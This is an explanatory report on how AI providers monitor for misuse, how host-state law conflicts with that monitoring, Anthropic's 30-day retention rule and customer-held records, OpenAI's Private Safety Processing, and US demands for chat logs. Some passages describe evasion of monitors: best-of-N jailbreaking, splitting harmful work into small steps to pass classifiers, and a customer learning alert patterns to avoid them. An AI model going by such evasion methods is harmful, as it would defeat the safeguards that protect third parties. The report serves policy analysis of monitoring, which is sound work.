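# When host-state law conflicts with an AI provider's own safety monitoring

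## How providers monitor for misuse and how law can interfere

An AI provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others, directly or through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. Providers monitor for misuse by checking prompts, answers and account behaviour for signs of cyberattacks, fraud, weapons work and other harmful use, and they block requests or close accounts when they find it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. The banned accounts can include some that broke commercial terms or came from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, so the total is not a count of dangerous users.

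Monitoring creates records, which are stored on a server in some country and controlled by some company. A host state is a country whose law applies to a deployment because the servers, the records, the customer or the provider's staff are there. One deployment can have several host states. If a hospital in Lyon uses an American company's model on servers in Ireland, then France, Ireland and the United States are all host states, each with its own courts, police and privacy rules.

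### The path of a request

Suppose a claims handler at an insurer in Madrid pastes a medical report into the company's AI assistant and asks for a summary. The insurer is the customer, the organisation that uses the model under contract. The text is at first in the insurer's own application, on servers it owns or rents, most likely in Spain, but it may soon leave. *Extended AI Features*, a help page from Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to law firms, has listed the United States as the storage and processing location for Fable 5, an advanced Anthropic model.

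The application sends the request to the model on either the provider's own service or a cloud company's, and this choice largely determines who holds the data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and does not make prompts or answers available to OpenAI. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, says that AWS itself stores and processes any traffic it keeps for abuse checks and shares none of it with the outside companies that made the models. So the company monitoring the insurer in Madrid for misuse may be Microsoft or AWS rather than the model's developer.

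The country where a request is processed or stored also varies. Under Microsoft's standard deployment, the request stays within the geography the customer chose. Under its "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process the request in any geography where it runs the model, but it still stores data in the chosen one. If an AWS customer allows requests to travel between regions, the retained copy instead stays in the region that processed the request.

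The model itself does not store the exchange. Anyone with a usable copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the provider. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for example, so a company can run that model on its own machines without OpenAI seeing any requests. Monitoring a closed model therefore depends on the provider and its cloud partners holding the only copies of its weights.

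A real-time classifier scores the request or the answer while the model is working, and can block it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude, the company's model, each of which checks for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The classifier runs on whichever company's servers are handling the request and checks data as it passes through, so it needs no stored record.

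A filter of this kind has trouble detecting misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Any single attempt may look like an odd question, so the provider has to compare the attempts to recognize the attack. This is called cross-session detection, and it requires logs of prompts, outputs, account details and safety scores. In the Madrid case, a log entry might contain the medical report, the summary, the insurer's account number and the classifier's verdict. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if a law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

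Some customers use zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs once it has answered a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the older safety checks that work under ZDR judge each interaction separately, which limits what they can detect. It presents a system meant to fill that gap. Even for ZDR customers, OpenAI retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

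Automated systems also do most of the review after an interaction has taken place. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an account that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as one running an automated influence operation. Microsoft first uses AI models to examine a sample of suspicious traffic, and employees see prompts only when the system has flagged them or when they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. Microsoft keeps the data store used for human review in the customer's geography, and for deployments in the European Economic Area the reviewers work there too. The reviewers' location matters legally because a country's courts can order employees there to open records they can access.

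The provider's response depends on what it finds. Microsoft informs the customer by email and usually allows it to explain or fix the problem, but may suspend access after severe or repeated abuse. In the Madrid example, the notice would go to the insurer, which holds the account, rather than to the claims handler. With consumer accounts, the provider deals with the person directly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which an automated flag goes to a trained reviewer and can lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. It also describes a separate investigation for cases that may involve serious violence. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. A state may then hold a copy of the record that the provider cannot control.

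### Whom the records protect and whom they expose

The case for monitoring rests on protecting third parties, who never agreed to anything and may never learn that a model played a part in harming them. Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's systems had detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human review, the company banned the account but did not tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. Writing to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) stated that the company would refer the same account under its revised criteria. She also disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the suspect's name became public.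 DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting law enforcement.

The Tumbler Ridge case provides limited support for monitoring. The automated system worked, and a reviewer would have had nothing to judge without a record. But the judgement was wrong and the ban did not keep the user out, so the case does not show how much violence monitoring prevents.

The same records also expose users to government demands. People tell chatbots things that they would not type into a search engine. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) cites a technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, who points out that what a government can obtain depends on what the company collects, how long it keeps it and whether it can link it to a person. Abdalla describes an American child-safety case in which the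 government asked OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts that the user had shared with an undercover agent. The request helped to solve the case, and Abdalla considers it properly limited. The same method would work equally well for finding everyone who had asked how to organise a strike or leave a religion. The patient in Madrid, whose report may sit in a log in Virginia, has to worry about a foreign government as well as their own.

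### What a law can do to monitoring

Lawful access powers let police, courts or intelligence services compel an AI provider to hand over data or assist them. A Canadian production order, for example, obliges a company to give the police records that it possesses or controls. These powers often reach abroad. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*, an article by the Canadian law firm Osler, points to Canadian orders against foreign companies with only a "virtual presence" in the country, a British act on overseas production orders and the European Union's e-Evidence Regulation. Global Network Initiative's *Government Interventions in AI* notes documented police demands for chat logs in the United States and Britain. A demand may come with a gag order that forbids the company to tell anyone about it, including the customer. Forced disclosure doesn't stop the provider from scoring requests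 and banning accounts, but it makes every record the provider keeps riskier for users.

Data localization laws can also interfere with monitoring by splitting data across countries. These laws require data to be kept in a country or limit sending it abroad, though the OECD notes that there is no generally accepted definition of data localization and that some writers count only explicit requirements to keep data in the country. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires companies to store important data inside the country, and METI, Japan's economy ministry, finds the law's definition of such data unclear. By early 2023 there were 100 localization measures in 40 countries, according to the OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, and more than two thirds of them combined a storage requirement with a ban on transfer. If an attacker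 uses accounts in two countries, each country's data may show only part of the pattern, and staff in one country may have no lawful way to see the rest.

Data residency comes from a contract in which the company promises to store or process data in a region the customer chooses. For example, OpenAI will store a Japanese customer's prompts in Japan, but it may process them elsewhere, and the promise does not cover account data, billing information or usage statistics. Residency also does not prevent a foreign court with jurisdiction over the company from ordering it to hand over the data.

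Lastly, a law can forbid a provider to look at its customers' data. Medical secrecy rules, for instance, might bar a hospital from letting a software company's staff read what its doctors type. Microsoft lets customers ask to opt out if they "don't have the right to permit" it to store their prompts for human review. If it approves the request, it turns off storage and human review, though automated checks may continue as each request is processed. On classified networks, such as those for which Anthropic built its Claude Gov models, secrecy rules can go further and shut out the provider's ordinary staff and systems. Restrictions on access affect human review and cross-session detection first. Real-time classifiers are the most likely to remain usable, provided that the law does not treat an automated scan as reading.

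### When two laws truly conflict

A true conflict of laws exists only where obeying one state's law means breaking another's, though a provider may also claim one when a legal demand clashes with its own safety practice. The United States Supreme Court applied a strict version of this test in 1993, in an antitrust case whose defendants included reinsurers in London. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, foreign defendants can hardly escape American antitrust law unless their home country's law compels them to violate it. Permission at home is not enough, because a company that is allowed but not required to do something can obey both states' laws by not doing it.

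OVHcloud, a French cloud company, faces a strict conflict between Canadian and French law. In April 2024 a Canadian court ordered the company and its Canadian subsidiary to give police the subscriber and account data behind four internet addresses, on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order did not cover the content of any communication. But France's blocking law forbids giving certain data to a foreign authority except through approved channels. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports that direct disclosure could bring up to six months in prison and a fine of 90,000 euros per violation, while refusal could bring contempt proceedings in Ontario. France did not object to the police getting the data, only to the company handing it over directly. Its justice ministry offered to speed up a formal request between the two governments, and OVHcloud had already preserved the records.

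The judge upheld the order in September 2025. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), written by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands, recounts her reasoning that the French law applied, but there was no real risk that France would prosecute, and the police were free to choose between the treaty and a domestic order. The lawyer calls this reasoning dangerous. He argues that a law binds whether or not prosecutors enforce it, and that Canadians would be outraged if a French or Chinese court ordered a Toronto company to break Canadian law. His argument is persuasive in principle, but a provider planning its defences should expect courts to ask how likely the foreign penalty is, since a blocking law that nobody enforces may offer little protection. Canadian authorities have since charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice.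 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed the charges in July and intends to contest them.

When a hospital's secrecy rules forbid it to leave prompts with a provider that insists on keeping them, a law conflicts with a company policy. The hospital must follow the law, but the provider can change its rule, grant an exception or lose the sale. Anthropic granted an exception because its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models was hard to reconcile with some customers' legal duties. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can now get temporary zero data retention (ZDR), though the classifiers and usage rules still apply.

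A contractual limit on monitoring can also look like legal compulsion. If a ministry buys access on condition that the provider never inspects its prompts, a court may enforce that condition. The provider can then truthfully say it has no right to look, though it could have turned the contract down. Milder agreements of this kind are routine. In most of the regions where OpenAI offers local storage outside the United States, it requires customers to accept an arrangement that keeps nearly all prompts and answers out of its abuse logs.

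Customers and regulators can reasonably hold a provider responsible for its retention policy and the contracts it accepts, because it can change the policy or refuse a contract. But it is not entitled to choose which of two valid laws to obey. Once it holds records that one state demands and another protects, it can ask a court to vary the order or urge the police to use the treaty. If both fail, it will break one of the laws. Leaving the country may prevent later demands but does not cancel an existing court order. The provider has far more freedom earlier, when it decides which records to keep and who will be able to read them.

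## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the move to customer-held records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ended zero data retention (ZDR) for them. Regulated customers objected, and on 1 September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets the customer hold the records instead. OpenAI had previewed a rival system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August.

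### The June rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, its term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and riskier if misused. The retention rule applies to Covered Models whether customers use them through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. The terms for its other models did not change.

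The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention (ZDR). It changed nothing for consumers or other businesses, whose data Anthropic already kept. According to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), written for corporate security teams, using either model voided a ZDR agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A customer could limit the effect by turning on retention in one workspace and using older models under ZDR in the others.

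Amazon Web Services (AWS) normally does not share its abuse-check data with the companies that made the models. But AWS's *Data retention* says that customers could not use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until they chose a setting that instructed AWS to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic, however, says that the retained data "stays in AWS". Both accounts can be accurate if Anthropic's systems read the records inside Amazon's data centres, but they don't make clear which company a court could order to produce a customer's prompts.

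Most Anthropic employees cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or a law requires it to be kept. Anthropic's developer documentation, *API and data retention*, allows flagged exchanges to be kept for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR.

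### What retained records can reveal

Anthropic wanted the records for cross-session detection, which it hopes will catch repeated jailbreak attempts, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. OpenAI has the same concern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either question alone could come from a student or a network administrator.

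Some invented numbers illustrate what a provider gains by connecting such requests. Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and a certain harmless-looking request comes from 2% of ordinary accounts and 30% of attackers. An attacker is then 15 times as likely to make the request, so under Bayes' rule, the odds that an account making it belongs to an attacker rise from about one in a million to 15 in a million, a probability of 0.0015%. If the provider has ten million accounts, about 200,000 ordinary users and three attackers will have made the request. The provider can't investigate them all, and it would be wrong to ban them.

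Now suppose one account makes several different requests of this kind, each independent of the others and with the same percentages. Each request multiplies the odds by 15.

| Requests from one account | Probability that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 2 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 6 | 92% |

A filter that scores each request separately and keeps no records would return 0.0015% for each of the five. The provider reaches 43% only if it still has some record of the first four requests when the fifth arrives.

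Independence here means that making one of the requests does not make the others more likely, either among ordinary users or among attackers. This assumption fails in real traffic because people ask related questions together. A company's own security tester might make all five requests in an afternoon. Suppose 2% of ordinary accounts make the first request, and each of those has an even chance of making each of the other four. One ordinary account in 800 will then make all five. Even if every attacker who made the first request also made the rest, the five together would raise the probability to only about 0.024%.

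Independence would also mean that only 0.24% of attackers make all five requests, so a monitor that looked only for this pattern would miss nearly all of them. A useful system has to weigh many patterns at once and link accounts, since an attacker can spread five requests across five accounts. It will still produce many false alarms. If 43% of flagged accounts belong to attackers, the rest belong to innocent users, so a person has to look at what each user was doing.

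An account's history helps more directly when credentials are stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse through credentials taken from business customers. An attacker with a stolen key can send requests that look ordinary individually but may differ from what the account's owner usually sends.

None of this shows that 30 days is the right period. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" and did not derive the 30-day figure. If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, a 30-day rule deletes the record of the first step before the second occurs. A longer period would catch more of these attackers but would also leave more confidential text in storage.

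### Why regulated customers objected

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI models, would not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had expected resistance. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company called retention essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests but acknowledged "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

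Professional secrecy was one obstacle. Rules restrict who may read law firms' privileged documents, banks' non-public information about companies, and drug makers' safety reports. Many customers told Anthropic that only their own employees could review flagged exchanges. Their staff already had the training and clearance for the material, and an outside reviewer could create a breach just by opening it.

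Anthropic's storage of data caused problems even if no person ever read it. When a firm lets another company hold its clients' data, it has to notify the clients, amend contracts and meet its own rules on storage and audit. Bank supervisors also examine how banks control outside suppliers. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks, spent months working with Anthropic on these questions. According to Help Net Security, they worked out who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could examine and when, if ever, a person could look at the data.

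A customer that controls its encryption keys can withdraw them if it no longer trusts the provider and can check when the provider used them, neither of which a contractual promise allows. Customers also gain some legal protection when the provider has no records to hand over. After a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because the company never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company.

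Forrester also suggested that retention might bring the government closer to seeing customers' data, because the 30-day period matched the one in a White House framework for sharing new models with the government. That framework covers models before their release, not customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence. Secrecy and custody are stronger objections, and they apply mainly to records the provider holds. Large companies have long monitored their own employees, and many of the objectors accepted that someone had to keep the data for a time.

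### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In its August announcement, OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering zero data retention while looking for misuse across related interactions. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, in which the AI consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide.

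When a safety classifier refers an exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, PSP encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own Amazon or Microsoft storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. According to Convective, OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy. If the customer uses its own key, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone.

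Storing only selected exchanges protects privacy better than storing everything, but it could weaken detection. The five requests in the illustration all look harmless, so a classifier that judges them one at a time might refer none of them. If the sampling rule picked one exchange in ten at random, the chance of storing all five would be one in 100,000. OpenAI could reduce the problem by referring mildly suspicious requests or sampling whole accounts. Convective's summary does not give the threshold for referral or the sampling rate.

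Automated systems then compare the stored exchanges, which software must be able to read even though OpenAI employees cannot, whoever holds the storage account. The August announcement did not disclose whose machines would run this analysis or how the software would access the decrypted text. One possible method is confidential computing, in which a processor isolates the data from the people who operate the machine. It can be combined with remote attestation, a cryptographic check that lets an outsider confirm which software is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali presents both as ways to give customers firmer guarantees than a written policy. He also lists unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer has to verify the monitoring software again each time the provider changes it.

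If the analysis finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category of activity and its severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can share some of them if it wants to appeal. The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies.

OpenAI has published the technical white paper it promised for September. The company's current API documentation refers customers to the paper's Appendix A for details of an arrangement called Private Retention with PSP. Under this arrangement, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers after giving written notice. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. The legal exception may cover little more than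 child abuse images, but OpenAI's wording is broader. A customer worried about government access should ask who can decrypt the logs under a court order.

The documentation also describes Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose on a customer if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep exchanges that its classifiers flag, and its employees may read them. The August promise of ZDR for frontier models is therefore conditional, and an approved customer can lose ZDR, but only after OpenAI notifies them in writing.

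### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Bloomberg reported Anthropic's plan a day after OpenAI published its own. Anthropic had worked with more than 100 customers before the September announcement, so it must have started well before OpenAI's preview. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own access rules and audit logs, and can encrypt the data with its own key. Anthropic explains in a general description of such keys that the key is kept in the customer's key-management service, which records every operation Anthropic performs with it. A bank can therefore see that Anthropic's systems have used the key, but it cannot keep them out entirely without disabling the monitoring.

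Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not said how long the window was. It was also unclear where the analysis ran. Wells Fargo's security chief said that the bank keeps its data while "Anthropic operates the detection". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* instead quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, describing "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software running inside the customer's own cloud account. For a customer in another country, the location determines whether the text has to leave its control each time the software analyses it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design by the time of that comparison.

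When the software finds a pattern, the alert goes directly to the customer, whose staff review it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a category and severity signal like the one OpenAI receives, though it does not rule one out. At the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that EFS allows it to "detect and respond to misuse", which suggests that the company expects to learn of some cases, but it did not explain how.

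Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are each opt-in, so two EFS customers can have quite different protection. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the customer does human review "by default", but the developer documentation mentions having "Anthropic Human Review off", which implies that it can also be on. A law firm with privileged documents should check that setting before it relies on the default. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and data transfer. EFS customers also lose batch processing, which lets them submit many requests for later completion. On Covered Models, a customer-managed key disables structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format.

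The real-time classifiers stay on under all of these options, whoever holds the logs, which limits what a customer can do with a single openly harmful prompt.

EFS reached Anthropic's API late in the year. It was still missing from a version of the developer documentation that listed Fable 5.2, which was designated on 9 November. By December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* offered "EFS ZDR" beside the older arrangement, now called "Legacy ZDR". Customers have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that completing the form does not guarantee access. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

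The temporary ZDR covers eligible customers' internal business applications. Nobody keeps monitoring records for these customers except for flagged exchanges, so Anthropic lacks much of the evidence it called essential in August. The company may consider screened businesses a small risk, or it may have been unwilling to lose them as customers for several months. Anthropic says it wants to make the transition smooth.

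### When the customer is the misuser

Customer review works well when the customer is the victim. If an outsider has stolen an engineer's access key, the company's security team wants to know, and it can phone the engineer. It can also deal with a dishonest employee better than a provider could, because it knows what the person's job requires. Customers can also recognise false alarms more easily. A bank can quickly check whether it ordered a test of its own defences, while a provider that receives only the label "cyberattack, high severity" cannot.

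The arrangement has a gap when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse. Suppose an interior ministry is an approved customer and its staff use a model to prepare break-ins to the phones of opposition politicians. They divide the work into small steps, and each request gets past the real-time classifiers. Under EFS, the alert goes to the ministry, whose reviewers can mark the case as authorised and let the work continue. They also learn which pattern triggered the alert, so they can divide the work differently next time. Anthropic may never find out unless it receives a signal of its own.

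OpenAI's design handles this case better because the warning doesn't depend on the ministry's honesty. OpenAI receives the category and severity and can suspend the account without anyone's consent. Its index of stored records might also help it notice if the ministry deleted one early, though the index could not restore the contents.

However, a label is weak evidence. The ministry can reply that its staff were testing the government's own phones, and it can choose which exchanges to show in support. OpenAI must then either close the account of a customer that may be honest or accept an explanation it cannot check. Safety Retention lets OpenAI read flagged exchanges, but the written notice warns the ministry beforehand, and a careful offender would stop using the account or move to another one. In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*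 (2026) that the companies differed over evidence. He thought that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI would keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. Under EFS, Anthropic may have neither the content nor the alert.

A state can create the same problem through a customer that would prefer to behave properly. If the customer is a private telephone company, the government might order it to help with surveillance and forbid its staff to tell anyone. Under EFS, the employees who receive the alert would be bound by that order. Under PSP, an automated signal can reach OpenAI before any official can suppress it, unless local law also prohibits sending the signal abroad. Neither design prevents the state from demanding the stored prompts from the telephone company, which now holds up to 30 days of them.

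Anthropic's main protection against a dishonest customer is choosing whom to admit. It has also reserved the right to withdraw temporary ZDR in response to misuse, but it has to learn of the misuse first. Banks are comparatively safe to admit because they have supervisors who can ask what happened to an alert. An interior ministry or a state-owned company may have no outside authority willing to ask. The months of work with American banks are therefore good evidence that EFS suits banks, but little reason to let a security service review its own alerts.

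## Police, court and intelligence demands for chat logs in the United States

American police, courts and intelligence agencies can demand the records that OpenAI and Anthropic hold, including records about users in other countries. Each kind of demand has its own conditions, and some never come before a judge.

### The legal instruments

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most demands in criminal investigations. A prosecutor can issue a subpoena for basic account details without asking a judge. Investigators need a court order for other account records, and to get one they must present specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to the investigation. They normally need a search warrant for message content. A judge grants a warrant only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

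The Act's text would let investigators obtain some stored content with less than a warrant. But in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution protects stored emails, and technology companies have generally insisted on warrants for content since then. National security investigators have separate instruments, listed in the last two rows of the table.

| Instrument | What it reaches | Who approves it | Whether the user learns of it |
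|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Name, address, login times, IP addresses, payment details | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury | If the company gives notice and no court forbids it |
| Court order | Other account records, but not content | A judge, on specific facts | If the company gives notice and no court forbids it |
| Search warrant | Prompts, answers and uploaded files | A judge, on probable cause | If the company gives notice and no court forbids it |
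| National security letter | Limited identity and billing information | A senior FBI official | Rarely, because the FBI can impose secrecy itself |
| Section 702 directive | Content and account records of foreigners abroad | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under procedures that a court approves for up to a year | No |

Police who use a warrant under the Act do not have to notify the user, so notice depends on the company. OpenAI promises in its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. A judge can impose a gag order if notice might, for example, lead a suspect to destroy evidence, in which case OpenAI tells the user once the order expires. Anthropic makes a similar promise and generally asks agencies that want a business customer's data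 to approach the customer first. In the Madrid example, the insurer might therefore hear of a demand, but the patient whose medical report is in the log would depend on the insurer to tell them.

Police can also ask a company to preserve an account's records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a warrant. No judge has to approve this request. A provider that normally deletes its logs after 30 days may therefore have to keep some of them for six months.

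### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act with email and rented computers in mind. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public over a network.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford scholar of surveillance law, believes that AI companies fit at least one of these categories. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that for over 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it. Courts have also counted search queries as content, and a prompt is much like a search query. The model's answer is content too, because the law defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning"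 of a communication. A safety label such as "bomb-making, high risk" may also be content under that definition, since it reveals what the user wrote about.

The comparison with websites shows that a prompt is a communication, but not whether the company receiving it is a communication service. Federal courts held in 2001 and 2005 that Amazon and the airline JetBlue were not communication services merely because customers sent them data through a website. Chatbot users likewise send their prompts to the company's own computers.

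The remote computing category fits better, because the company sells the processing of a user's text. However, the Act protects content in this category only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to read it for other services. Conversations might fall outside that protection if the provider's terms let it train models on them, or if it reads them to investigate misuse, so monitoring could weaken the legal protection of the records it creates.

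The federal government has so far acted as though the Act applies. An agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025 cited its provisions on both kinds of company, though Pfefferkorn acknowledges the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier application. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the warrant is sealed and its legal basis is unknown. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's policy mentions "a subpoena, court order, or warrant" without specifying which of these it requires for content.

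If the Act did not apply, users would depend on company policy and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else, such as a bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories.

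The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, holding by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of a man's location data from Google. According to *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, an analysis by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority also described emails, documents, photographs and calendars on a company's servers as "private materials". That remark does not bind lower courts. A prosecutor could argue that people choose to type prompts, whereas a phone records its location automatically, but this argument is weak because people also choose to write emails and documents. A provider now has good grounds to refuse any warrantless demand for prompts.

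### The search for a ChatGPT user

In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data (Brewster, 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*). Department of Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify the administrator of several child-abuse sites, whom they knew only by a username. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, including a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek.

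The prompts were unrelated to the crime but distinctive. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified the account by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and ChatGPT's answers. It ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, login credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

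Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, calls such a demand a "reverse prompt warrant" because investigators start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. She considers this warrant properly limited because it sought a single user whom the agent already had reason to suspect, and because a stranger was very unlikely to have entered the same prompt and received the same long answers.

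A warrant based on a more common prompt would expose far more people. EFF, an American digital rights group, gives "how to protect myself at a protest" as an example of a sensitive question. A warrant for everyone who had asked it could identify thousands of people with no connection to a crime. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the accounts "unambiguously", but the company has evidently been able to search for an account by its prompts and could presumably list many accounts in the same way.

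Google's experience suggests that these demands could multiply. After it began complying with geofence warrants, which seek data on phones that were near a crime scene, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. *Chatrie* concerned a geofence warrant, but the court did not decide whether that warrant was valid. State supreme courts disagree about whether police need a warrant for a similar kind of search, which identifies everyone who typed a given phrase into a search engine. Colorado's required one in 2023, but Pennsylvania's decided in 2025 that police did not need one.

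The Sherlock Holmes prompt was about five months old when investigators obtained the warrant in September 2025, well past the 30 days that OpenAI usually keeps abuse logs. OpenAI may have found the prompt in the user's saved chat history, or among records that another court had stopped the company from deleting.

### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 for using its articles to train models without permission. The newspaper wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its journalism, and feared that OpenAI would delete them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and store separately every output log it would normally have deleted, as FRB Law's *The Surveillance State* recounts. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Gülen (2025).

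The order required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it has a legal duty to keep them. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as affected, along with business customers who used its API, the interface for software developers, without zero data retention (ZDR).

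ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API traffic under zero data retention (ZDR) were exempt from the preservation order. ZDR customers had the firmer protection because OpenAI had none of their prompts or answers to preserve. Enterprise customers' chats were on its servers, and they were exempt because Judge Wang clarified on 27 May that the order did not include them, which another judge could decide differently.

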